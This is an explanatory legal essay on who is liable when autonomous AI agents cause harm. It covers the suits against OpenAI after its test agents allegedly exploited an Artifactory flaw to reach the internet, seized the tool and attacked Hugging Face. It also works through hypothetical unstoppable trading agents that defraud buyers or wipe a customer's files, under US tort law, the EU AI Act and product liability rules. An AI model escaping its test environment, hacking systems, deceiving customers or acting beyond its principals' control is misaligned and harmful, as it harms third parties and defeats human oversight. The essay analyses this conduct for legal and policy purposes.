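Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, relied on section 1714.46 in a suit against OpenAI dated 29 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone to access it, without permission. The group cites the section to preempt the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* quotes LASST as saying that developers can't escape the consequences by claiming "an AI did it". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

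AB 316 removes a defence, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The company could say that none of its staff knew about the intrusion while it was happening. That comes close to saying that the agents acted alone, and a judge would have to decide whether AB 316 allows it. LASST's best answer is its chronology. LASST alleges that agents had used a flaw in Artifactory, a software tool inside the test environment, to reach the internet by 26 May and took control of the tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed on 10 and 11 July.

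The case may end before any judge reaches that question. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST told Politico that, as far as it knew, no AI had hacked it. LASST claims that it was injured because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public. Section 1714.46 applies where AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and OpenAI can argue that the agents did not harm LASST.

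California's own suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, may not need AB 316, because its claims concern the company's own decisions about testing and what it told the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, and doesn't mention AB 316. Nor do the accounts from Reuters and CBS News. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a spokesperson's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. That may be a fair complaint about being singled out, but it is a poor answer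 on foreseeability, since a lab should expect a problem that every lab has seen.

No court had ruled on the state's claims by mid-November, and none appears to have interpreted section 1714.46. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who says a judge might order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and the exchange of evidence before trial might produce a fuller account of what happened. An order to monitor an agent would be useless against a launcher who can no longer reach it, but the exchange of evidence could still reveal the launcher's messages and test records.

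### A launcher who destroys the keys

Suppose a Californian rents a server on 1 September 2026, installs an agent that trades tokens, gives it a wallet holding $50,000 and tells it to make as much profit as it can. On 15 September the launcher destroys the server login and every copy of the wallet key except the agent's. On 1 September 2028 the agent persuades another Californian, a stranger to the launcher, to pay $80,000 for tokens it falsely describes as backed by dollars.

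If the agent cost one dollar an hour to run, it would have spent $17,544 over those 731 days. If its trading broke even, it had $32,456 left before the fraud and has $112,456 afterwards. The stranger can see this money on the blockchain, but no court order to the launcher can move it, so any compensation would have to come from the launcher's savings.

The two years between launch and fraud don't by themselves defeat the claim, because California's time limit for suing generally starts when the loss occurs or the victim discovers it, not when the defendant was careless. The stranger would have at least two years from the fraud to sue, and three for deceit. But deceit would be very hard to prove against the launcher, who neither made the false statement nor knew of it, so negligence is the more realistic claim.

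### Was the launch careless?

Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done in September 2026, with the knowledge available then. Under one well-known test, set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, a person is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a timer that shuts the agent down after six months would have cost $300 to add, and an agent left running for years had a 2 per cent chance of causing an $80,000 loss. The expected loss of $1,600 is more than $300, so leaving out the timer was careless. Nobody can measure P, so the two sides would argue mainly about its value.

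The stranger would have good evidence that the precaution was practical, because the developers of TEE_HEE had given their agent a seven-day timer for handing back control. There was also evidence of the danger, since Lobstar Wilde had given away its whole token holding in February 2026 and OpenAI itself had called the Hugging Face attack in July a "warning shot". The launcher could reply that an advanced model's hacking is weak evidence that a small trading agent will lie to customers. A court would not require the launcher to have foreseen the exact fraud, only that general kind of harm. An instruction to maximize profit, with no rule against deception, would make the fraud easier to foresee.

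Mondaq notes that without the autonomy defence, companies will depend more on records of testing, monitoring and human oversight. Someone who launched an agent and deleted its logs along with the keys would have no such records.

The stranger faces a more serious obstacle in general negligence law. Courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, meaning losses that don't result from injury or property damage. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a leak from an underground gas storage facility at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles. Businesses that lost customers when residents moved away could not recover their losses, because the gas company had no special relationship with them. The launcher has no relationship with the stranger. The stranger could reply that the agent took the $80,000 directly, whereas the Aliso Canyon businesses lost income indirectly,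 and a court might accept that difference. AB 316 doesn't help the stranger here, because it doesn't change the law on who owes a duty of care.

### Duties after the launch

Suppose that on 10 January 2028 a stranger emails the launcher to say that the agent cheated them out of $500. US law sometimes requires people to deal with a danger they created earlier. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, states that a person who realizes that an earlier act created an unreasonable risk must take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if the act seemed safe at the time. The rule was written for physical harm, so the stranger would be asking a court to extend it to financial loss.

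Manufacturers have similar duties. Under a later Restatement, a seller must warn customers about a danger discovered after the sale if the danger is serious enough to justify the effort and the seller can identify the customers, reach them and assume they don't know about the risk. A seller usually has to recall a product only when a government orders it or the seller has already started a recall, though California's standard jury instructions let jurors find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall. The launcher sold nothing to the stranger and doesn't know who the agent's next customer will be, so a duty to warn individuals makes little sense here.

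The launcher could still act in January 2028 without any keys. The server rental is or was in the launcher's name, and the hosting company might end it after one phone call. The launcher could also publish the wallet's address and report it to exchanges and stablecoin issuers. If a jury concluded that a call to the host would have stopped the agent, the launcher's silence between January and September would be a separate ground for liability, and the lost keys would not excuse it. The launcher would have much less to report if the agent had moved to another host or ran in a sealed machine on a decentralized market.

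### Public nuisance

In California law, a public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, so defrauding one stranger would not qualify. The state would have a better argument if the agent had taken the same $80,000 by defrauding 400 people of $200 each. It would also have to show interference with something that nuisance law protects, such as people's use of their property. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the state accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organizations and services. Tricking people out of tokens is further than that from traditional nuisance cases such as pollution and blocked roads.

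Nuisance law could suit an abandoned agent because California doesn't require the defendant to control the nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court held paint companies liable for having promoted lead paint for use in homes decades earlier, although they didn't control the houses where it remained. The companies had to pay towards the clean-up, and a court could likewise make someone who launched an agent they can't stop pay someone else to try. Other states disagree. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over Johnson & Johnson's opioid painkillers, partly because the company no longer controlled them after selling them.

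Governments bring most nuisance suits, since a private person has to show a special injury that differs from everyone else's. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, claims the power to bring common-law actions in the public interest. A state is unlikely to use that power against a hobbyist whose agent has cheated one person.

### Abandoned oil wells

Giving up property often ends the owner's rights but not their responsibilities. Oil and gas wells are a clear example. An unplugged well can leak methane or contaminate water long after production ends, so US states require operators to plug wells with cement when they stop producing. Selling a well doesn't always transfer the whole duty, and California can pursue some earlier operators if the current one can't pay. The state also requires operators to post a bond that it can use if they disappear. In 2019 the Supreme Court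 of Canada held that the trustee of Redwater, a bankrupt oil company, could not simply disclaim its worthless wells and leave the clean-up to others.

The comparison supports the view that the launcher should have shut the agent down before leaving. Under such a rule, the launcher would have had to shut it down on 15 September 2026 or keep the means to do so.

However, the duty to plug wells comes from detailed legislation, and AB 316 contains nothing like it. Regulators usually know who drilled a well because drilling requires a permit, but launching an agent doesn't. A well also stays in place, so a state crew can plug it years after the operator goes bankrupt, and the US infrastructure law of 2021 set aside $4.7 billion for such orphaned wells. A state crew may have no way into a sealed agent, or may not know where it runs. A bond would also help less, because regulators set bonds for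 wells with the cost of plugging in mind. Shutting down a rented server costs almost nothing, so a bond based on that cost would leave nearly all of the stranger's $80,000 unpaid.

### Escaped and feral animals

An agent is more like an animal than a well, because it moves around and acts without instructions. Under the common law in most US states, a person who keeps a wild animal such as a tiger is strictly liable for injuries caused by its dangerous nature. Neither the keeper's care nor the animal's escape is a defence. If the law treated the agent like a tiger, the stranger wouldn't have to prove that the launch was careless. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only after learning that that animal is dangerous (many states have special rules for dog bites). If the law treated the agent like a domestic animal, the email of 10 January 2028 would be decisive, because the launcher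 learned from it what the agent was like.

The *Restatement (Second)* ends a keeper's liability when a native wild animal escapes and returns to its natural state, as when a fox rejoins the local foxes. A launcher might claim this exception for an agent that has run on the open internet for two years. But the exception makes sense for the fox because the area already had foxes, so the escape added little to the danger. The agent was a new danger that would not have existed without the launch.

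Feral cats are a better comparison for agents that copy themselves. California makes it a crime to abandon an animal, but nobody can trace a kitten born three generations later to the person who abandoned its ancestor. Similarly, if the stranger had dealt with a copy of a copy, records linking it to the first agent might be the only way to reach the person who launched the original.

The animal rules don't transfer easily to agents. Courts know what tigers and cats do, but they have no settled idea of what a trading agent does, and the same software may be harmless with one set of instructions and dangerous with another. The strict rules also cover injuries to people and damage to property, but not lies told to customers. Unlike a tiger's keeper, who did not design the animal, the launcher chose the agent's goal, its budget and whether it could be stopped, so the agent's behaviour reflects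 the launcher's decisions.

### Changing the facts

**The launcher keeps the keys but never looks.** This launcher is in a weaker position, because they could have logged in after the January 2028 email and ended the agent within minutes. Ignoring the agent would be a continuing failure of care, similar to MJ Rathbun's operator telling that agent to handle criticism by itself. The stranger is also much more likely to get paid, since the wallet holds enough to cover the $80,000 and a court could order the launcher to return it.

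**Someone else modifies the agent.** Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in the agent's control panel in June 2027 and rewrites the agent's instructions, which leads to the fraud. AB 316 also covers the intruder, who "modified" the AI, but the intruder may be impossible to find. A jury might assign 50 per cent of the blame to the intruder, 40 per cent to the launcher for leaving the panel exposed, and 10 per cent to the stranger for ignoring warnings. In California, defendants who share the blame for a financial loss are each liable for all of it except the plaintiff's share. The launcher would owe $72,000 of the $80,000 loss instead of $32,000, and could try to recover the difference from the intruder.

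If the launcher dies, California lets a victim sue the estate even when the loss occurs after the death, but generally only within one year of the death, whether or not the claim had yet arisen. If the launcher died on 1 March 2028, the stranger would have six months after the fraud to sue, but if the launcher died on 1 February 2027, the deadline passed seven months before the fraud. A court might hesitate to bar a claim before it existed, but the statute's wording favours the heirs. An agent can therefore easily keep running after the time to sue its launcher's estate has expired.

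### Three objections to liability

A launcher can argue that later events broke the chain of causation. For example, markets may have changed over two years, the agent may have gathered memories that nobody chose, or an intruder may have altered it. Courts excuse a defendant when an extraordinary later event produces the harm, but they are less likely to do so when the risk of that event is what made the conduct careless. A person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can't escape liability by arguing that a child fired it. AB 316 makes the launcher's argument harder, since a claim that the agent's own decisions broke the chain looks much like the defence the statute bars. The statute still allows evidence about causation, so courts will have to distinguish that evidence from the barred defence. If an intruder had completely rewritten the agent, the launcher would have a much stronger argument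 than if the agent had drifted on its own, because the harm would have come from another person's instructions.

Free speech gives the launcher a narrower defence. US appeals courts have treated source code as speech that the First Amendment protects, as in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. California is testing the limits of that protection in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, in which the Attorney General accuses two organizations and three men of unlawfully distributing code for 3D-printing firearms. Someone who only published an agent's code could rely on free speech arguments. The launcher in the example also rented a server, supplied $50,000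 and started the program, and a court could impose liability for those acts without restricting what anyone publishes.

The worry about open-source software is harder to dismiss, because AB 316 has no exemption for people who give their work away. The EU's new product liability rules, by contrast, exempt free software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who improves a framework such as OpenClaw may have "developed" the AI in an agent that a stranger launched. Open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility, but a defrauded third party never accepted the licence. The volunteer should win most such cases, because publishing a general tool is rarely careless and the launcher's choices matter far more. But defending a lawsuit costs money even if the volunteer wins, and an unpaid developer may stop contributing rather than take the risk. A clear rule that publishing code is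 not the same as running an agent would remove most of this risk without reducing the launcher's liability.

### Destroying control as the careless act

The best answer to the argument that causation was broken is that the careless act was destroying the keys. On 15 September 2026 the launcher knew the agent would keep acting, might behave badly, and could not be corrected afterwards by anyone. Everything that happened later, including the changes the launcher would call unforeseeable, was a reason to keep a way of stopping the agent. The Dutch court that convicted Pertsev reasoned the same way, although in a criminal case.

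Launchers can legitimately say they gave up the keys to reassure investors that nobody would steal the money. But that only justifies destroying the power to spend. A launcher could keep a separate control that stops the agent but cannot touch the wallet, or share that control among several keyholders. Someone who also destroyed the power to stop the agent has a much weaker excuse.

The stranger would still have to prove that keeping the keys would have made a difference. If the fraud took an hour and nobody had complained about the agent before, a launcher who had kept every key might have learned of it only after the $80,000 was gone. The stranger would then do better to rely on the lack of a timer, which would have shut the agent down in early 2027 whether or not anyone was watching.

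## The EU AI Act and product liability rules when no provider can be found

A victim in California has to find whoever launched an agent in order to sue. Two European Union laws offer some help even when the launcher cannot be found. The AI Act gives national authorities powers over dangerous AI systems, and a new Product Liability Directive lets victims claim from other companies when a product's manufacturer is missing. But lawmakers wrote both laws for products that companies make, sell and can recall, so neither fits an ownerless agent well.

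### Who the AI Act covers

Under Article 2, the Act covers providers anywhere in the world who put an AI system on the EU market or into service there. It also covers foreign providers and deployers when people in the EU use the system's output. An American whose agent sells tokens to someone in Lisbon is therefore probably covered.

Someone who writes an agent and runs it is usually its provider, and also its deployer unless the use is purely personal. Someone who launches an agent anonymously could argue that they are not a provider, because the AI Act defines a provider as acting under their own name or trademark and they used neither. A court would probably reject this argument because it would reward people for hiding their identity.

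The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, involve a practice that Article 5 prohibits, or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. One of those rules requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI. The volunteers behind a framework such as OpenClaw can therefore rely on the exemption more easily than someone who uses it to launch an agent that talks to customers.

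Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a person who turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of the new version. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this article but kept the rule that the original provider then stops being responsible for that version. The original provider still has to share documents and give technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. When the person who made the change is anonymous, the main duties pass from an identifiable company to someone authorities can't find.

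Agents that call on other agents make this worse. Srinivasan notes on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that a deployer may not know which other companies' agents its own agent used, in which case each company sees only part of what happened.

### Is a token-trading agent high-risk?

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend its use if they think it may be dangerous, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act. After a serious incident, a deployer who cannot reach the provider must report to the authorities directly. The Act thus covers the case of a missing provider as long as a deployer remains, but has no equivalent rule for a system with neither.

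A system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III or is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. It does not list trading tokens or promoting a memecoin, so Article 14 would not require even a known launcher living in the EU to keep a way of stopping an agent that does only these things.

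A provider who sealed a high-risk agent so that nobody could stop it would break Article 14 of the EU AI Act at launch, however the agent behaved afterwards. This is the closest the Act comes to banning unstoppable agents, but it doesn't apply to the trading agents that people have tried to build this way, such as Spore.fun's.

Some agents with wallets could be high-risk for other reasons. One that assesses people's creditworthiness before lending to them would probably qualify, and so might one that recruits workers through a platform such as RentaHuman. But the classification depends largely on the purpose the provider intended. If an abandoned trading agent started lending on its own, no person would have intended that use, and Article 25's rule on changes of purpose also requires a person to have made the change. A court might decide that a launcher who told the agent to make money by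 any means had intended whatever it did, but the Act doesn't settle this.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, and one factor it must consider is whether a human can override the system. It can add uses only within the areas already listed, and token trading does not clearly fit any of them, so Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act to cover it.

### Representatives for foreign providers

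Article 22 of the AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before supplying a high-risk system. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the authority why. An authority could therefore still have somebody to question after a provider has vanished. But someone who wants to stay hidden won't appoint a representative, and the requirement doesn't cover agents that aren't high-risk.

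Article 54 similarly requires foreign makers of general-purpose AI models to appoint a representative in the EU, but exempts open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The representative is responsible only for the model. If an agent ran on a copy of Alibaba's Qwen, a representative of Alibaba would have no way of knowing who had downloaded it.

EU law has a stricter rule for some ordinary products. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) allows a business to sell toys, machinery or radio equipment only if an identified company or person in the EU is responsible for the product. That party's postal address must appear on the product, its packaging or an accompanying document. The rule applies only to products covered by a fixed list of laws, which doesn't include the AI Act.

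### When the rules start

Most of the duties described so far do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025, with new bans on some AI-generated sexual material from 2 December 2026 |
| Representatives for foreign makers of general-purpose models (Article 54) | 2 August 2025 |
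| Transparency (Article 50) and action against systems that present a risk (Article 79) | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight, deployers' duties, representatives and changes of provider (Articles 14, 26, 22 and 25) for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same four articles for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use by the relevant date stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, a system's date is when the first unit of its type and model reached the market or went into service. If somebody launched a borrower-scoring agent in November 2027 and then abandoned it, the agent could run for years without coming under Article 14, and identical copies it started in 2030 might also be exempt. If the agent rewrote itself enough to count as a significant design change, the duties would begin, but they would fall on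 the missing provider.

### Acting against a dangerous system without its provider

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale meet EU rules. One of them would normally handle an ownerless agent. The Commission's AI Office has sole charge of a system built on a general-purpose model mainly when the same company or group made both, and a launcher has usually borrowed somebody else's model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, which reproduces the article, the authority would proceed as follows:

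1. It evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, once it has good reason to think that the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights.
2. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the operator to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
3. If the operator fails to do so, the authority itself restricts or bans the system in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled.
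4. It notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. The period is 30 days if the system breaks one of the Article 5 prohibitions.

For a token-trading agent, the procedure may end at the evaluation. According to a recital (an explanatory note at the start of the Act) reproduced in Springlex (2024), the procedure covers high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules. An agent that lies to customers might be prohibited, because Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause them significant harm. An agent that hides that it is an AI might break the transparency rules in Article 50. But an agent that loses other people's money through bad trades, without deceiving anyone, probably breaks neither article. Article 82 lets authorities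 act against dangerous systems that comply with the Act, but only if they are high-risk.

The type of harm is another obstacle. Regulation 2019/1020 lists consumer protection among the interests a dangerous product can threaten, while Article 79 of the AI Act mentions only health, safety and fundamental rights. An authority dealing with fraud would have to argue that the agent threatens a fundamental right, probably the right to property in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

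If no operator can be found, the authority has nobody to order to correct the system. An "operator" is a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, and a company that only rents out a server is none of these. The authority could reasonably treat silence as a failure to act and impose its own ban, although Article 79 doesn't address a missing operator. Before doing so, it must normally give the operator at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act at once, provided it hears the operator as soon as possible afterwards. A person who launched the agent and came forward late could use that right to be heard.

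A ban of this kind stops people from supplying the system, but it does not switch off a program that is already running and that nobody is supplying. Regulation 2019/1020 mentions a stronger remedy, destroying a product or making it inoperable, but the authority requires this of the economic operator (the manufacturer, importer or other business responsible for the product), so it would need another way to make the host end the program.

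### Removing content and blocking access

Regulation 2019/1020 also lists the minimum powers that every market surveillance authority must have. These authorities can demand documents, information or corrections from the economic operator, ban or recall a product, and impose penalties. They can also investigate for themselves, for example by buying a product under a false identity and taking it apart. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 74.5*, a copy of one paragraph of the AI Act, they can do this remotely. Investigators could pose as customers and record what an agent tells them, but could not examine a program sealed inside a TEE.

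When no one responsible for the agent can be found, the authority's most useful power is one that obliges outside companies to act. If a product presents a serious risk and nothing else would work, the authority can demand the removal of content about the product from an "online interface", or a warning to visitors. If nobody complies, it can require internet companies to restrict access to the interface. An agent that finds its customers through a website could lose most of them this way.

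The definition of an online interface weakens this power. It covers software that gives customers access to an economic operator's products and is run by the operator or on its behalf. An unknown person who launched an agent can still be an economic operator, so an anonymous website should qualify. It is less clear whether the site qualifies if that person has died, or has given up control and takes no earnings, because it is then hard to say on whose behalf the agent runs it. A post on X promoting the agent's token may not qualify either, because the token isn't the AI system that the authority is regulating.

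Blocking also does not stop the agent. Even if the host complies in full, the agent can keep trading through smart contracts, email people, or buy another domain name and start again, because the order covers access to the site and not the program behind it. The host may well close the account anyway, which would be more effective than anything the authority can require under this power.

If the server is in another member state, an authority can ask its counterpart there to use its powers, and the counterpart can refuse on only a few grounds, such as a lack of information or serious disruption to its own work. The regulation gives no such right when the host is in a country outside the EU, such as the United States or Singapore.

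No authority is known to have used Article 79 or the blocking power against an AI agent. That is weak evidence about whether they would work, because Article 79 has applied only since August 2026. The nearest example comes from data protection law and involved an identifiable company. In 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to withdraw its chatbot app from German app stores or comply with EU law. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. An authority facing an ownerless agent would have no company to ask, so it would have to start by reporting the agent to intermediaries like these.

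### Software as a product

The AI Act has no compensation scheme for victims. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives them a claim that doesn't require proof of carelessness, unlike a negligence claim in California. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

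The Directive covers products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the date as 9 December, as the Directive itself did until a correction in May 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover products from before 9 December, so under the original wording neither law would have covered a product that reached the market on that day. Truth Terminal, Lobstar Wilde, MJ Rathbun and Spore.fun's agents all predate the cutoff, and it was never certain that the 1985 rules covered software.

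According to the recitals to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Source code by itself isn't a product because it is only information. Someone who develops software for their own use can be a manufacturer, but only if they first use it in the course of a commercial activity. Launching an agent to sell subscriptions meets that condition, but launching one to trade your own savings probably doesn't.

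According to the recitals of the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. However, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, unless the defect comes from software or updates still within the manufacturer's control. Manufacturers have this control as long as they can still supply updates. Someone who launches an agent and destroys the keys needed to update it can therefore argue that a later defect was outside their control. The victim's best reply is that an agent nobody can correct was already defective when it was released.

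The range of harm is much narrower. The Directive compensates for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. The recitals state that purely financial loss, breaches of privacy, and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Most of the harm from agents with wallets has been financial. A person whom an agent tricked into buying worthless tokens would have no claim under the Directive, even against a solvent manufacturer with an office in the EU.

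A victim might still recover the value of lost cryptocurrency in one situation, where an agent deleted the only copy of the victim's private key. The deletion would destroy data, and the Directive covers all the material losses that result. The victim could argue that these include the coins nobody can now spend.

### Who pays when the manufacturer is missing

Article 8 of the Directive sets out whom the victim can claim from:

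1. **The manufacturer**, including anyone who substantially modified the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied it. The maker of a defective component is liable as well.
2. **The importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative**, if the manufacturer is outside the EU. If there is neither, the victim can claim from a company that stored, packed or dispatched the product.
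3. **Each distributor**, if the victim can't identify any of these in the EU. A distributor escapes by naming one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.
4. **An online marketplace**, on the same one-month terms, but only if it led consumers to believe that it was supplying the product itself or that the seller was acting under its authority.

The product liability rules work well for a faulty toaster from an unknown factory, because somebody physically brought it into the EU and sold it. An agent can reach its customers without any importer or shop. A cloud company that rents out a server would not count as a fulfilment service provider, because it doesn't store, pack or dispatch goods. A victim would have a better claim against a website that sold access to other people's agents. If the website knew its supplier only as a wallet address, it would struggle to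 give the victim a useful name, so the requirement to name suppliers gives such sites a reason to find out who they are.

If the agent used a model that a company supplied commercially, the victim could also try to claim from that company as the maker of a component, but would have to show that the model itself was defective. The company would argue that the harm came from the launcher's design or instructions, which is a defence under the Directive. Victims cannot claim from volunteers who supply free and open-source software outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, a company that builds such software into its own product should be liable for it instead. If an anonymous launcher built the software into the agent, the volunteers remain exempt and the victim has no identifiable party to claim from in their place.

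The time limits are fairer to people harmed by anonymously launched agents. A victim has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, both what went wrong and who is liable. All claims expire ten years after the product reached the market or went into service, or after 25 years for injuries that were slow to appear.

### Funds for victims with no defendant

If nobody in this list can be held liable, or those who are liable have gone bankrupt or no longer exist, Article 8 allows each country to compensate victims through an existing fund or a new one. Under the article, the fund should preferably not use public money, but the recitals let each country choose between public and private money. The fund would compensate only the kinds of damage the Directive covers, so it would not help people defrauded by an agent.

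Road accidents are the obvious comparison. Under the EU's 2009 Motor Insurance Directive, every member state must have a body that compensates people injured by an unidentified or uninsured vehicle. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau does the same, funded by a levy on insurers. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria*, the UK Supreme Court did not allow a woman to sue an untraced driver as a person unknown, but she could have claimed from the Bureau.

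The main difference is that countries must compensate victims of untraced drivers but may choose whether to compensate victims of defective products. Funding is also simpler for cars because drivers must have insurance, and careful drivers' premiums already help pay for the harm caused by those who flee. Nobody has to insure an agent, but a country could instead put a levy on hosting companies and model providers. If 500 victims a year each lost €4,000, the fund would need €2 million a year, or 20 cents from each of ten million paying customers. The companies would object to paying for agents they had never dealt with, though careful drivers could make a similar objection.

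A fund that compensated people for harm by unidentified agents would be vulnerable to fraud. EU law lets countries limit or refuse payments for property damage by unidentified vehicles, because a driver could dent their own car and blame a stranger. Faking a loss to an agent would be easier, since a person could launch an agent anonymously, have it empty another of their own wallets, and claim the money back. Paying only for physical injuries would avoid most of this fraud, but it would exclude financial and reputational harm, which is most of the harm agents have caused so far.

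### One agent under both laws

Suppose an anonymous person launches an agent on 1 February 2027 on a rented server in Frankfurt. The agent runs an open-weight model, trades tokens, and sells a tool for managing cryptocurrency through its own website. In March 2028 it persuades a buyer in Lisbon to pay €20,000 for tokens that it falsely describes as backed by euros. That month, the tool also wipes a folder on a customer's computer in Warsaw. The folder held family photographs and the only copy of a private key to €6,000 in bitcoin.

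The agent isn't high-risk, so its launcher had no duty under Article 14 to make it stoppable. The Portuguese authority could treat the false claims as prohibited deception and ban the agent in Portugal, but there would be nobody it could order to correct the agent. It could then ask the German authority to have the tool's pages removed and, if nobody complied, to make the hosting company block the site. New customers could no longer reach the agent that way, but neither authority could use these powers to stop the program or take control of its wallet. If the hosting company closed the account voluntarily, the agent would stop, but the wallet's key and the Lisbon buyer's money might both become unreachable.

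The Lisbon buyer has no claim under the Product Liability Directive because the loss is purely financial. The Warsaw customer has a much stronger case, since the tool was a commercial product, it destroyed private data, and wiping a customer's folder is an obvious malfunction. But the customer bought it directly from the agent, so there is no importer, distributor or marketplace to claim from. Unless Poland has set up a compensation fund, the customer gets nothing for now.

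If a subpoena or a careless payment revealed the launcher's name in 2033, the Warsaw customer could still sue, since the ten-year limit would not expire until February 2037. The launcher would be liable without any proof of carelessness, and could be made to pay from their other assets even if they had no keys. The German and Portuguese authorities could then send the launcher their orders and impose fines. Those orders would not stop the agent if it had moved to another machine and the launcher could not reach it.

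## Companies without members and property without owners

European law looks for a person or company behind an agent, but US company law may allow a company with only an agent behind it. Bayern (2014) argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that a person can form a limited liability company (LLC), bind it to follow a program's decisions, and withdraw. The company could still own property, sign contracts and sue, and the program would in practice exercise those powers.

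### How a company could lose its last member

An LLC is a US business form whose owners, called members, don't normally have to pay its debts. A contract called the operating agreement determines how it makes decisions. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, sets out four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the program decides.
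3. The founder transfers the program's equipment, and any intellectual property in it, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members.

The dispute is mainly about step 4. Bayern relies on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that a number of states have adopted. Section 701(a)(3) dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Section 110(c) lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and the 90-day rule isn't on the list, so the founder could write an agreement that removes the limit. The 2013 revision moved the list to section 105(c) and added a comment that supports Bayern by describing all the grounds for dissolution in section 701 as defaults, except dissolution by a court or by state officials.

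State laws vary. New York's default period is 180 days, but Fagan notes that the operating agreement can set a different one. Virginia's law has no default limit, according to Bayern. Bayern (2019) points out on a University of Oxford law blog that one permissive state would probably be enough, because other states apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

A founder could get much the same result in a state that insisted on members. Two LLCs could each become a member of the other before the founder left both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to promise to vote no. (Eleven would be enough.)

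### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, thinks neither the statutes nor the courts would allow a company without members. Bayern's reply to Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) sets out the objections. New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading a company stops being an LLC when the last person leaves. Scherer also expects courts to reject a company run only by software as an absurd result that no legislature intended.

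Bayern answers that New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law lets an LLC continue for a time without members. The uniform act also allows people to register an LLC before it has any members. These provisions are a good answer to the claim that a company without members is a contradiction, but they are weaker evidence that legislators accepted companies that permanently lack members, because a newly registered company is usually expected to gain an owner.

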